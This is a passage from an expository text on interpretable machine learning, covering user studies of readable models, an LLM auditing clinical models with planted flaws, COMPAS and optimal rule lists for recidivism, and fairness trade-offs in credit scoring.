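| 4. With a warning | 403 | Saw the model's price and a message about the odd layout | 0.00 |

The gap in the first experiment was about $37,000, which is small compared with an overestimate of several hundred thousand. In each of the three experiments that used the real two-bathroom apartment, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price. The evidence that a visible formula does harm is therefore limited to very odd cases, but there is no sign in these experiments that it helped people catch a mistake.

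Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that people who understood the formula correctly guessed that the model would give a high price, and this guess may have raised their own estimate. People with the black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower number. The second reason is that the coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this second explanation, because the gap came back even without the guessing step. It disappeared when a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

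That message is a remedy that is easy to add, but it requires knowing which cases to flag. The researchers propose training a second model to detect unusual inputs, and asking people for their own estimate before they see the first model's.

The participants were asked to price apartments, not to judge whether $350,000 was a reasonable value for a bathroom. The result therefore applies more to a loan officer or doctor who uses a readable model case by case than to an inspector who searches the model for faults. The researchers did inspect the model this way. They saw from its coefficients that extra bathrooms would cause problems and built their test around that, which they say would have been harder with a black box.

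### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing whether people notice errors when they inspect a model. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 in 1994 US census data. Six got an additive model with plots of its shape functions, and five got boosted trees with SHAP plots. The researchers had tampered with the data beforehand, and their questions directed participants to each affected input.

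| Problem | Found by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the average age (38) replaced the real one | 4 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two inputs both recorded education | 3 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

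On average, each person found 2.5 of the six problems. This overstates their skill at reading plots, since finding the last two depends more on general caution. Participants found the four faults in the data in 11 of 44 possible cases (25%), with any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as a find. They nevertheless rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The false ages produced a spike at 38, the same kind of fault as the filled-in lung measurements in the Boston intensive-care records. One participant using the additive model noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This failure differs from the one in the apartment experiments because the participant saw the spike and rationalized it. Others trusted the software because it was public and popular.

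Eleven people are too few for a comparison of the two tools, so Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some machine learning experience. Half of them saw plots with scrambled labels, which made the least important inputs look like the most important. People with the additive model answered more questions about the plots correctly than people with SHAP and found the work less demanding. They were also more doubtful about the model when the labels were scrambled. This is the best evidence among the experiments here that a readable model has an advantage over a post-hoc explanation.

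The advantage did not extend to decisions. Few people in any group said they suspected a problem with the data or the model. About two thirds thought the model was ready for use, and scrambling the labels did not significantly change that share. Only 1.9% could accurately explain what the score on a shape function or the matching SHAP plot meant, and 48% misunderstood it completely.

### People who work in the field

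Data scientists often know little about the subject of the models they check, and most of those in the small study were unfamiliar with the census data. For *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) instead recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing. The school group saw models predicting which Portuguese students would fail their final year, and the property group saw models predicting which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. Each person worked with one interpretable model (a linear formula or a decision tree) and one black box, with or without SHAP.

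Participants had to predict the model's output for a given student or house, and then name the input that mattered most to the model overall. Neither task showed a significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes (p = 0.30 in both fields for the first task, and 0.09 and 0.11 for the second). Both groups rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

People had particular trouble with the tree. They tended to pick whichever input was at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, although the instructions had told them which inputs were important. In the property group, the 76 people with a tree mostly split among three answers (30, 24 and 20). Of the 84 with a linear formula, 71 chose the same input, the grade of the house.

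Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be as explainable to their users as interpretable models, but their tasks don't support a conclusion that broad. People with a black box also got a list of the inputs ranked by importance, which nearly gave them the answer to the second task, and some participants misread that task anyway. The survey took nine or ten minutes, and nobody had to find an error. A fairer conclusion is that working in a school or in property does not make a formula or a tree easy to use at first sight.

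### A model that fails every Black man

Extreme unfairness should be the easiest fault to see. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is right for 93.7% of candidates because most people pass, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right for 94.8%.

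Eighty-three crowd workers saw eight candidates with the model's predictions. Of the 28 who saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on where the model came from, 12 (43%) reported a problem with race or gender. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts and similar candidates. Fewer people in each of these groups reported a problem with race or gender. The extra information was true but irrelevant to whether the model was fair. People who saw all of it agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. None of the 83 worked out the model's rule.

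Correll and colleagues deliberately hid the rule, so their experiment is a warning about dashboards rather than readable models. The rule fits on one line, and most people who read it would presumably object at once. Printing a rule is most useful when, as here, the rule itself is plainly wrong. The spike at 38 and the asthma effect are harder to recognise as faults, because the reader has to know something about the data or the disease that the model does not show.

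### An AI model as the inspector

Software can do some of the checking for errors. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, inspect 32 models that predict death or dependency after a stroke. The models included logistic regressions, EBMs, boosted trees and neural networks. Twenty-four of them had one planted flaw each, and the other eight had none. Some of the flawed models underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden step in risk with no medical basis. The AI could only submit made-up patients and examine the predictions, without seeing inside the models.

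The AI inspected each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). It missed the flaw all three times in one model, a logistic regression, the simplest of the four kinds. A conventional program written to find these three types of flaw found all 24. The AI's instructions also named the three types, which gave it a hint.

The AI raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described something real but tiny, such as one of the many small steps in a tree-based model. The AI reported the most problems in EBMs, at 22.5 per run, compared with 19.0 for boosted trees, 4.1 for neural networks and 1.5 for logistic regression. Anyone who reads an EBM's curves also has to decide which of many small jumps matter. It helped that the AI almost always listed the planted flaw first, but on clean models 21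 of 24 runs still reported at least one problem.

These results weaken one argument for interpretability by design, because the AI found large flaws in black boxes as reliably as in models that people can read. The experiments didn't test whether the AI would do better if it could see an EBM's curves. The flaws were bigger than some real ones. Most shifted the log-odds of a bad outcome by 1 or reversed a substantial effect, and the AI missed only the smallest reversal, of an effect of 0.29. The asthma effect in the pneumonia model was even smaller, at −0.22.

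### Whether experts do better

Supporters of readable models can reply that a crowd worker with ten minutes and nothing at stake is a poor stand-in for a doctor who knows the disease and has time to study every curve. This is plausible, and it fits both the asthma case and how Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the fault in their own formula.

In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. But the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was weak, at −0.27, so experience accounts for about 7% of the variation in confidence. One participant with four years of experience saw no red flags in the scrambled plots, while another with two months was worried by the spike in the late thirties. The survey measured experience with machine learning, not knowledge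 of the subject.

None of these experiments gave doctors a readable medical model with planted faults and enough time to examine it. The physicians in Münster who inspected the readmission model had much better conditions than any of these participants, but that model had no planted faults, so there is no way to tell how many faults they missed.

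## Recidivism prediction: short rules against COMPAS

Many criminal defendants in the United States receive a risk score that neither they nor the judge can inspect, whereas the physicians who repaired the pneumonia model could see every curve in it. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. In 2016 the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was based on 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. The vendor, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret.

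ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the test behind ProPublica's main finding. The data came from Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more (medium or high risk) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. It then checked whether each person was arrested again within two years.

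| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Rated low, among those with a new arrest | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| New arrest, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same risk in both groups. The last row of the table roughly supports this.

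### Why both sides could be right

A hypothetical risk score rates people as high or low risk. In each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those rated high reoffend and 30% of those rated low do, so the score is perfectly calibrated for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 70 | 30 |
| Rated low | 30 | 70 |
| Reoffend | 42 + 9 = 51 | 18 + 21 = 39 |
| Rated high but don't reoffend | 28 | 12 |
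| False positive rate | 28/49 = 57% | 12/61 = 20% |
| Reoffenders rated low | 9/51 = 18% | 21/39 = 54% |

The groups reoffend at the same rates as in Broward County, 51% and 39%, and the errors are very unequal even though the score means the same thing for everybody. More generally, let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of those rated high who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders rated low. Then

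false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If a score has the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate for two groups with different rearrest rates, its false positive rates for them must differ, unless it never wrongly rates anyone high risk. With Broward County's rearrest rates, equal values on those two measures would make the false positive rate for black defendants 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, so the difference in rearrest rates accounts for much of the disparity but not all of it.

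*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reviews proofs that, except in trivial cases, no score can both be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups, although a score can come close to both under looser requirements. A judge who wants a score of 7 to mean the same for everyone will care about calibration, while a defendant who was never going to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. This conflict applies to interpretable models as much as to secret ones.

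### A rule list that matches COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether courts needed a secret model at all. They wrote CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best possible list of if-then rules, and ran it on 6,907 of the defendants in ProPublica's data. In most rounds of testing it returned this list or one very like it:

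| Order | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male and aged 18–20 | Will reoffend |
| 2 | Aged 21–22 with 2 or 3 prior offences | Will reoffend |
| 3 | More than 3 prior offences | Will reoffend |
| 4 | Everybody else | Won't reoffend |

The prediction comes from the first line that fits the person. A 22-year-old with three prior offences matches line 2, while a 24-year-old with the same record matches nothing before line 4.

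Over ten test sets, short rule lists correctly predicted whether people would reoffend 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by nearly two percentage points between test sets, so the two were about equally accurate. Predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right for about 55% of people. When Angelino and colleagues limited the lists to age and prior offences, accuracy was again similar to that of COMPAS. The resulting rule predicted reoffending for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Angelino and colleagues note that Julia Dressel and Hany Farid confirmed in 2018 that a logistic regression on the same two inputs has similar accuracy to COMPAS.

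COMPAS was at a disadvantage in this comparison because CORELS was trained on Broward County's own records, while COMPAS came from outside the county and Northpointe seems to have developed it for people on parole. But eight other algorithms, including random forests, were trained on the same local data, and none was significantly more accurate than CORELS. This fits Rudin's argument that complexity adds little accuracy when the outcome is partly random given the inputs.

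### How the search proves that a list is the best

CORELS minimises the share of training cases that a list gets wrong, plus a penalty of 0.005 for each rule. It built its lists from about 122 candidate conditions, which allow too many combinations to check one by one.

It avoids most of that work with a method called branch and bound. Because the first matching rule decides a person's prediction, rules added later can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones. The mistakes and rule penalties so far therefore set a minimum total for every longer list with the same beginning. Suppose the best complete list found so far has three rules and gets 33% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.345. Another list has only two rules but has already misclassified 34% of people, so its minimum is 0.35. The algorithm can discard it and every list that starts with the same two rules. When it has examined or discarded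 every possibility, the best list it has found is provably optimal.

A further bound comes from defendants with identical inputs. If 100 defendants share the same inputs and 40 of them reoffended, any rule will be wrong about at least 40 of the 100. The search took about a minute on average with this bound, but ran out of memory after more than two hours without it. With or without the bound, most of the search time goes into proving that no better list exists. The full algorithm usually found the best list within about a second.

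The proof applies only to the training data, this type of rule list and the chosen penalty. It doesn't guarantee that the list will be the most accurate on new defendants, but it does show that the developer didn't give up too early on finding a good short list.

### The same disparity in plain view

Angelino and colleagues report that their short rule lists had the kind of disparity that ProPublica found in COMPAS, a much higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. The lists did not use race, and when the researchers made race available, none of the optimal lists included it. But black defendants in the data were younger and had more past crimes on average (4.4 compared with 2.6), so they were more likely to match a rule that predicts reoffending. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which even a model that used only age had a similar disparity.

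Readability still affects what people can argue about. Anyone can see that the first line of the list flags a 19-year-old man as a future offender, but not a 19-year-old woman with the same clean record. A defence lawyer can object to that, or to counting a fourth offence from long ago. COMPAS includes questions such as whether a parent ever went to prison and how often the person has barely enough money to get by. A defendant can object to these questions too, but can't find out how much the answers affected the score.

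Using fewer inputs reduces clerical errors, as Rudin argues, but doesn't eliminate them. Angelino and colleagues point out that officials have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published score with only nine factors, in serious criminal cases.

### Auditing a score from the outside

ProPublica also tested whether COMPAS gave black defendants higher scores than similar white defendants. It fitted a logistic regression that predicted medium or high scores from race, age, sex, prior offences, charge severity and whether the person later reoffended. With the other inputs held fixed, black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

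Wang and colleagues reject the inference that COMPAS therefore depends on race. The formula is secret, so neither side could check it directly, and ProPublica's regression is a post-hoc explanation. Race can have weight in the regression because it is correlated with something in the formula that the regression omits or represents badly. For example, the regression assumed a particular shape for each effect, and COMPAS does not seem to use age linearly. Wang and colleagues cite a reanalysis that found no apparent dependence on race after a more flexible adjustment for age and criminal history.

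Sarah Tan, Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed a more systematic audit in 2018, called Distill-and-Compare. The auditor fits two readable models of the same type to the same inputs, one to predict the secret score and the other to predict what people did, and then compares them. If the curve for young age rises much more steeply in the model of the score than in the model of outcomes, the score probably exaggerates the risk of young people. The auditor needs only a set of past scores and outcomes, not access to the software.

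An audit that reconstructs COMPAS with a readable model can still be missing some of the inputs COMPAS used. A statistical test by Tan and colleagues indicated that ProPublica's data probably lacked an important one. An auditor's conclusion could also depend on which kind of readable model they chose, since the two additive models that Chang and colleagues fitted to Florida defendants disagreed about race. If the court used the rule list instead of COMPAS, auditors would not need to reconstruct the model.

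### Florida and Kentucky

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues used records of 1,954 people in Broward County and about 250,000 in Kentucky to predict six categories of crime over six months and over two years. They compared four kinds of readable model with methods they classed as black boxes, including random forests, boosted trees and logistic regressions with too many terms to read comfortably.

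In Broward County, the best readable model's AUC was within 1.7 percentage points of the best black box's on every two-year task and within 2.6 points on every six-month task. The best readable models also beat COMPAS and the PSA on most tasks. In Kentucky, the differences were 0.7 to 0.9 points over two years and 0.4 to 1.5 over six months. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no practical loss. That seems fair, though boosted trees were the best black box on every Kentucky task, and a gap of around one point on so large a dataset is probably not due to chance.

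How much accuracy is lost depends a lot on how simple the model has to be. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that fits scorecards with whole-number points, produced a Kentucky card whose only input is the number of prior arrests. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. A person with zero or one prior arrests has a 12% risk of a new conviction within two years. The risk is 27% with two arrests, 50% with three or four, and 73% with five or more. The next table compares the AUC of this kind of card with those of the PSA and an EBM.

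| Model | Black | White | Other races | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 0.692 | 0.713 | 0.653 | 0.714 | 0.709 |
| RiskSLIM card | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.620 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
| EBM | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.753 |

The card ranks people about as well as the PSA, a score already in use, but the EBM is three to five points better for the four large groups. A court that requires a card this short gives up much more accuracy than one that accepts the EBM's set of curves.

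The card and the EBM were calibrated for black and white defendants and for men and women. The PSA was also calibrated at lower scores, but not at the highest scores, which few people had. All three models overestimated the risk of reoffending for people of other races, who made up only 2.49% of the sample.

These results don't resolve ProPublica's complaint. Wang and colleagues tested calibration and AUC by group, but deliberately left out measures that compare the scores of people with the same outcome, reasoning that these depend on a subjective judgement about which inputs are biased. If black and white defendants in Kentucky have different conviction rates, a calibrated score will generally have unequal false positive rates there too.

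Readable models transferred to a new place no better than black boxes. Models trained on Broward data predicted two-year reoffending of any kind less well in Kentucky than models of the same type trained there. AUC was 5.1 to 8.6 points lower for black boxes and 4.6 to 12.0 points lower for readable models. Readability did help reveal one likely reason: almost all the Broward scorecards used age, and none of the Kentucky ones did. The two datasets also defined reoffending differently, so geography may not account for the whole loss.

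### Requiring a model to be both fair and readable

The developers discussed so far optimised accuracy and looked at fairness afterwards. Wang and colleagues did not try to correct the remaining disparities, because most correction methods transform the inputs or predictions in ways that make a model hard to read. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, made fairness a requirement in the search for the best tree.

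Their method treats a decision tree as a network of pipes. Each person enters at the top and flows left or right at each branch until they reach a prediction. Yes-or-no variables record which input each branch uses and what each endpoint predicts, and a solver picks the values that classify the most people correctly. Fairness is one more constraint:

| share of group 1 predicted to reoffend − share of group 2 predicted to reoffend | ≤ δ

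The developer chooses δ, the largest gap allowed, and can write similar constraints for false positive rates or for the share of reoffenders the tree identifies. The trees had at most three levels of branches, so a person could follow any prediction in three steps.

Across three datasets, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than these trees for a given gap between groups. On ProPublica's data, Jo and colleagues compared a two-level tree with a neural network trained on inputs from which they had removed the correlation with race. The network was about three points more accurate, but none of its results had a gap below 0.15, while the trees could get the gap close to zero.

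Trees that treated groups almost equally were much less accurate. The trees' accuracy on these data ranged from 68% down to 55%, and a model that predicts that nobody will reoffend scores about 54.5% while treating all groups identically. A tree at the bottom of that range is therefore fair mostly because it barely distinguishes between people. The solver reached its three-hour limit on some of the largest trees, so better ones may exist.

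Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon Sets*, examined how much fairness can vary among models that are both short and accurate. Listing every good scorecard would take too long, so they used a solver to find the two extremes, the card that most favours one group and the card that most favours the other. Each card could have only a limited number of non-zero weights, and its error had to be within a set margin of the best card's. They measured the margin as a share of the difference in error between the best card and a model that always predicts the more common outcome. If those two had errors of 30% and 45%, a margin of 20% would allow errors of up to 33%.

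On samples of 500 people from ProPublica's data, with the 20% margin and at most five weights, every card predicted reoffending more often for African-Americans than for everyone else. The smallest possible gap averaged 18.7 percentage points. With more weights, the range of possible gaps widened until it included zero. Tightening the accuracy margin to 1% also required more weights, at least 14.

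The extra length may help less than this suggests. When Langlade and colleagues used 4,000 people instead of 500, every card within the 20% margin correctly flagged a larger share of African-American reoffenders than of other reoffenders, however many weights it had, though the bias was worse in shorter cards. Jo and colleagues probably reached near-equality with small trees because they were willing to give up more accuracy than this margin allows.

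*SoK*, a survey of such conflicts by Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), cites a theorem that for a simplified model there is generally a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. It also describes experiments in which the effect of using fewer inputs varied with how closely the inputs, the outcome and the protected trait were correlated. The result for short COMPAS cards therefore may not hold for other data.

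### Arrests and flawed records

All the Broward results count a new arrest or charge as a new crime, and this may be the most serious objection to them. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 36% and 24%. A score perfectly calibrated to those records will rate the first group as more dangerous, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Prior arrests have the same bias, so it affects the inputs as well as the outcome. Someone who reads the rule "more than 3 prior offences" cannot tell from it how much of the count reflects policing.

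Wang and colleagues used convictions instead of arrests in Kentucky, partly for this reason. That excludes people who were arrested but not convicted, but people the police never arrest won't have convictions either. In Broward they had to use charges because they lacked data on later convictions.

ProPublica's dataset also has a clear error. Its records ended in April 2016, so people who got their scores after April 2014 could not be followed for a full two years. ProPublica left out the ones who had not reoffended but kept the ones who had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it affected the share of people rated medium or high risk who reoffended, and the vendor's defence relies on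 that kind of figure.

The correction makes the tie between CORELS and COMPAS less impressive for both. If only 36.2% of people reoffend, predicting that nobody will is right 63.8% of the time. Applying COMPAS's overall error rates to the corrected data gives an accuracy of about 66%, roughly two points better. Because the best models barely beat a trivial one on this benchmark, it is weak evidence about whether readable models are as accurate as complex ones. The Kentucky data are better evidence.

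Kentucky also adopted a readable score, the PSA, in 2013. Wang and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson which found that racial disparity in pretrial release seemed to grow afterwards. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for black and white defendants. But judges in different counties applied the score differently, and white defendants gained more across the state.

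## Lending: does a simpler credit model treat groups more fairly?

A lender that wants a readable credit model often starts by dropping inputs or sorting applicants into a few broad classes. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that, under certain assumptions, a more complex model could be both more accurate and fairer. They accept that people can audit a simple model more easily.

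### What the theorem says

The lender ranks its applicants and funds as many as it can afford, starting from the top. Each applicant belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A simple ranking sorts applicants into cells, each of which fixes the values of some inputs and leaves the rest open, like a leaf of a short decision tree. Everyone in a cell gets the same score, the cell's true average chance of repaying. Efficiency is the average chance of repayment among the funded applicants, and equity is group D's share of them.

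Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that two applicants with the same inputs are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to, and that every combination of inputs occurs in both groups. They count D as disadvantaged only if, of any two types of applicant, the type more likely to repay has more members of A for each member of D. They also assume that no two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average.

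They then prove two results about simple rankings that lump together applicants with different chances of repaying. Any such ranking has a more complex replacement that is at least as efficient and equitable however many loans the lender makes, and more efficient and more equitable for some number of loans. If the simple ranking ignores group membership, using group membership raises efficiency and lowers equity.

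### Four types of loan applicant

Suppose that 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and that two facts determine how likely they are to repay.

| Steady income | Clean repayment record | Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| No | No | 20% | 10 | 40 |

To keep its model simple, the lender looks only at income. The 100 applicants with a steady income have, on average, a 75% chance of repaying, and 30 of them belong to group D. If the lender can afford 40 loans, it picks 40 of these applicants at random. On average, 30 of the loans will be repaid and 12 will go to group D.

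Kleinberg and Mullainathan would improve this ranking by putting first the ten members of D who have both a steady income and a clean record. The other 30 loans go to the remaining steady earners at random. The lender can now expect 31 repayments, and about 17 loans go to group D.

The proof shows that some move of this kind is always possible. Usually some cell contains members of D who are better risks than its average, whom the lender can move up, or members of A who are worse, whom the lender can move down. The hardest case is a ranking in which every cell that mixes good and bad risks contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a ranking must place some member of A above a member of D with identical inputs, a disparity the lender can still correct. For some rankings, the correction works only if the lender moves a random fraction of otherwise identical applicants,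 which would be hard to explain to those who aren't moved.

The example also shows the second result. Steady earners in group A repay 77% of the time and those in group D 70%, because more of group A have clean records. A lender that knows only income and group, and cares only about repayment, will therefore put A's steady earners first. If it also knew repayment records, it would have no reason to consider group.

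The next table compares four ways of choosing the 40 borrowers, with expected numbers rounded.

| What the lender uses | Loans repaid | Loans to group D |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 12 |
| Income, with D's ten strongest applicants first | 31 | 17 |
| Income and group | 31 | 0 |
| Income and repayment record | 36 | 8 |

The last row makes it harder to conclude that simplicity is unfair. A lender that uses both income and record but ignores group membership makes fewer loans to group D than one that uses income alone. With these applicants, no ranking that ignores group membership can beat the income-only ranking on both measures. To get the improvement in the second row, the lender must treat people with the same income and record differently because of their group, which American law generally forbids when the groups are defined by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the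 groups could instead reflect something like geographic disadvantage, which many institutions take into account. They add that lawmakers should know the drawbacks of a ban before they impose it.

Group membership can even be more useful to a lender than any single fact that determines repayment. Suppose that members of A have a 90% chance of having each of three strengths, members of D have a 10% chance of having each, and anyone with at least two of the strengths repays. If a lender can check only one thing about each applicant and can fund half of them, 97% of its borrowers repay when it lends to everyone in A, compared with 91% when it lends to everyone with one particular strength.

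Kleinberg and Mullainathan point to a real-world parallel in hiring. Some American localities stopped employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr found in a field experiment that racial disparities in callbacks then increased, perhaps because employers used race to guess who had a criminal record.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The strict definition of disadvantage matters. In an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, group A does slightly better than group D on average (18.2% against 17.4%), but group D does better both among people who have a certain feature (82.5% against 72%) and among those who don't (5.0% against 4.7%). This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses once people are split into subgroups. Here, adding group membership to the simplified ranking helps group D, and the resulting simple ranking can't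 be improved on both measures.

Real credit files probably also violate the assumption that group membership makes no difference to repayment once the lender knows the inputs. If members of one group can more often borrow from relatives in a bad month, and the file doesn't record this, then applicants from different groups with identical files are not equally likely to repay. Even the most complex model built on those files is then a simplification, and a lender using it has the same incentive to consider group membership.

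The theorem also doesn't cover every readable model. A more general version applies to any ranking that ignores group membership and gives each cell its true average, so it would cover a calibrated scorecard with only a few possible totals. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave linear models as an open question. A linear formula can give almost every applicant a different score, and applicants with the same score needn't repay, on average, at the rate it predicts. Both points also apply to additive models, so we can conclude little from the theorem about the logistic regressions and EBMs that a lender might choose for their readability.

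Sushant Agarwal proves a similar result in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* without the strict definition of disadvantage. He measures unfairness as a weighted sum of errors. Refusing a good payer in D counts at least as much as refusing one in A, and funding a defaulter in A counts at least as much as funding one in D. If a simplified ranking ignores group membership, there is always a more complex one that is fairer by this measure, more accurate, and more favorable to group D. The more complex ranking again moves some members of D ahead because of their group.

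Agarwal prefers this measure because a perfectly accurate ranking is also perfectly fair by it. However, that ties fairness closely to accuracy, so it is less surprising that the two improve together. The measure can also reverse which ranking counts as fairer in the loan example. Suppose we count only two kinds of error, refusing good payers in D and funding defaulters in A, and weight them equally. The income-only ranking makes 42 such errors and the ranking that uses both facts makes 40, so the second is fairer by this count, although it makes fewer loans to group D.

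### The FICO challenge

Both theorems show that a better complex ranking exists, but they don't show that a bank will find it. The complex models that lenders train could therefore be more or less accurate than simple ones, and more or less fair.

FICO's public competition in 2018 tested accuracy. Rudin's group entered a model that Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) describe in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. The model sorts the 23 inputs into ten themes, such as delinquency or the age of the applicant's accounts, and calculates a risk of default for each. A weighted sum of these ten risks gives the final prediction. Within a theme, each input adds or subtracts points. For example, an external risk estimate below 64 adds 1.799 points, and one above 80 subtracts 1.094.

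Training restricts the weights to keep certain relationships in the expected direction, so an improvement in the external estimate can never raise the predicted risk. In their later paper, Chen and colleagues argue that a model without this constraint might rate somebody as riskier for having a longer credit history, which could break fair-lending rules. The design itself can therefore prevent some unfair decisions, even if nobody reads the model.

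The later paper compares the readable model with many others, averaging results over ten test sets. Some of the others used the original inputs, and some used the same inputs cut into ranges, as the readable model does. XGBoost is a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | Ranges | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | Ranges | 73.1% | 0.801 |
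| XGBoost | Ranges | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | Ranges | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost | Original | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Two-layer neural network | Original | 68.4% | 0.750 |

The first four rows are effectively tied, because accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test sets. Cutting the inputs into ranges helped every kind of model. The large gain for XGBoost is odd, since boosted trees can choose their own cut-offs, and may mean that nobody tuned the black boxes very carefully. Still, there is no sign here that the readable model lost accuracy.

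A team from IBM won first place with a much simpler model. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), its entry had two rules with three conditions each and was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the most accurate model. Under one of the rules, given in *TED* (2018), an applicant is a good risk if they have at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 70, and revolving balances of no more than 63% of the credit limit. FICO's data scientists judged entries partly by trying to predict each model's output from its explanations, a test that suits a very short model.

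Accuracy alone makes the two rules look better than they are. When Chen and colleagues tested IBM's method, it got 71.1% of cases right, but its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, was only 0.621. A lender that needs to rank applicants, for instance to charge riskier borrowers more, would lose a lot by using it.

The competition's data don't record race or sex, so they can't be used to test whether simpler models are fairer. About half of the borrowers had fallen seriously behind, far more than in most loan portfolios, so the accuracy results may not carry over to ordinary lending. Rudin's group also doubted that a company would want to publish such a model. They wrote in 2018 that they might have served FICO's customers better than they had served FICO, which could prefer to keep its formula secret.

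### Disparities at an actual lender

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) measured both the accuracy and fairness of credit models, using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. None of the models used sensitive attributes as inputs. Alcarva compared approval rates using the disparate-impact ratio, which is the rate for a disadvantaged group divided by the rate for other applicants. The disadvantaged group was defined by ethnicity and social position together.

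A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67. Among people who would have repaid, the disadvantaged group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower than the other group's. A neural network ranked applicants better, with an AUC of 0.792, but had a lower ratio of 0.58. This matches the loan example, where better information about repayment reduced group D's share of the loans.

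Alcarva then tried several ways of narrowing the gap. Reweighing gives more weight in training to applicants whose combination of group and outcome is rarer than it would be if group and outcome were unrelated. It raised the ratio to 0.85 but lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are correct. It produced a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, both better than the plain logistic regression.

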